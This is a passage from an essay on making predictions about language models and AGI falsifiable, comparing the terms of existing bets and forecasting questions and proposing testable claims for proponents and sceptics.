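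Finally, JWS didn't expect primarily-LLM systems to become good at controlling robot bodies, especially in new situations. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The company built the robots' network, π0.5, by adding a part that produces movements to a model trained on images and text. This is evidence against the prediction, but the robots still made mistakes, and JWS didn't define "good". Whether π0.5 is "primarily" a language model is also debatable, since its developers trained it on a great deal of robot data. Assembling a model Ferrari, as the Metaculus question requires, would be a clearer test, and no system is known to have met all of that question's criteria.

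JWS's most extreme prediction was that models like these wouldn't help build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for collecting a star's energy, within 15 years. The prediction can be proved wrong until 2039, when the 15 years end.

### Terms that would settle a dispute

A testable claim about language models needs seven terms, and the wagers and the weaker Metaculus question provide only some of them.

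| Term | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Marcus and Brundage | Alexander and Vitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model or lineage | Any | Any | Any image generator |
| Permitted additions | No assembly of specialised sub-systems | Some tailoring, but not ten separate systems | No limit |
| Evidence that the language model contributes | None | None | None |
| Task | Four tests | Eight of ten tasks | Three of five prompts |
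| Cost limit | 100 hours of play, for the game only | About $1 million and ten person-weeks per task | Ten pictures per prompt |
| Date | Forecasters estimate it | End of 2027 | 1 June 2025 |
| Judge | The author and two experts, if people disagree | A panel both sides accept | Gwern, if they disagreed |

All three lack the first and third terms. Naming a lineage would avoid the vagueness of "current AI approaches" in the AAAI survey, but it would help very little if the name were also vague. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* includes the prediction that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate, although "alternative architectures may do better". Marcus suspects that even GPT-4 wasn't pure, so there may be no product to test. The market's creator planned to judge the outcome by "general consensus" and, according to Manifold, declined to bet because that was not well defined.

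The forecasts that Planned Obsolescence scored in August 2026 specify more clearly what can be added to a model. One gave an 80% chance that during 2026 an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. It ruled out special fine-tuning and any harness that gave more help than an existing one, Claude Plays Pokémon. The author judged that AI had already done this, after Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. A harder forecast, about the card game Slay the Spire 2, required a generic harness. Agents with a harness built for that game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one, so they wouldn't have met the standard even without the harness requirement.

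The author used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether an agent had ever organised a child's birthday party from start to finish. One answered that it had probably happened but gone undocumented, and the other did not. A claim should therefore also specify whether judges need a public demonstration or may decide, as Marcus and Brundage allow, that a task is feasible.

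The next table rewrites one claim from each side. The proponents claim that a language model can be extended into AGI. The test for this claim uses the tasks from the Marcus–Brundage bet, because both men agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The sceptics' claim is Marcus's prediction about pictures. The numbers are suggestions, which the two sides could change before the test but not after it.

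| Term | The proponents' claim | The sceptics' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model or lineage | A transformer that its developers first trained to predict text | The best image generator on sale that is built into such a network |
| Permitted additions | Further training, saved notes, search and code execution, with nothing made for one task | Checking and redrawing its own pictures, but no separate program that arranges the scene by explicit rules |
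| Evidence that the language model contributes | With an open model from 2024 in the same harness, the system does at most four tasks | Adding a program that arranges the scene at least halves the errors |
| Task | Demonstrate at least eight of the ten tasks | Get at least 10 of 100 new scenes wrong, with one final picture for each |
| Cost limit | $1 million of computing per task | $10 per picture |
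| Date | By 31 December 2029 | On 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Three people whom both sides accept in advance | Three illustrators who don't know which system drew each picture |

The proponents' claim fails if no eligible system has demonstrated eight tasks by the end of 2029. A success by a system with a hand-built planner wouldn't count. The claim also fails if every system that succeeds can still do five or more of the tasks when the 2024 model replaces its newer network, since the newer network would then have contributed less than proponents supposed. Either result would refute this version of the claim but leave open whether some extension will eventually work.

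To test the sceptics' claim, somebody would write the 100 scenes after the company had released the generator and keep them secret until the test. This would answer Marcus's objection to famous prompts. A hundred scenes are enough to separate good systems from bad ones. A generator with a true error rate of 20% has about a 0.2% chance of making nine errors or fewer, and one with a true error rate of 5% has about a 3% chance of making ten or more.

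Nine or fewer errors would refute Marcus's claim, whatever he then called the generator. With ten or more, he would be right that failures were still easy to find, but he also blamed them on limitations inherent in language models. That explanation would fail its test if a program that arranged the scene by explicit rules did not halve the errors, which might then come from how the system draws.
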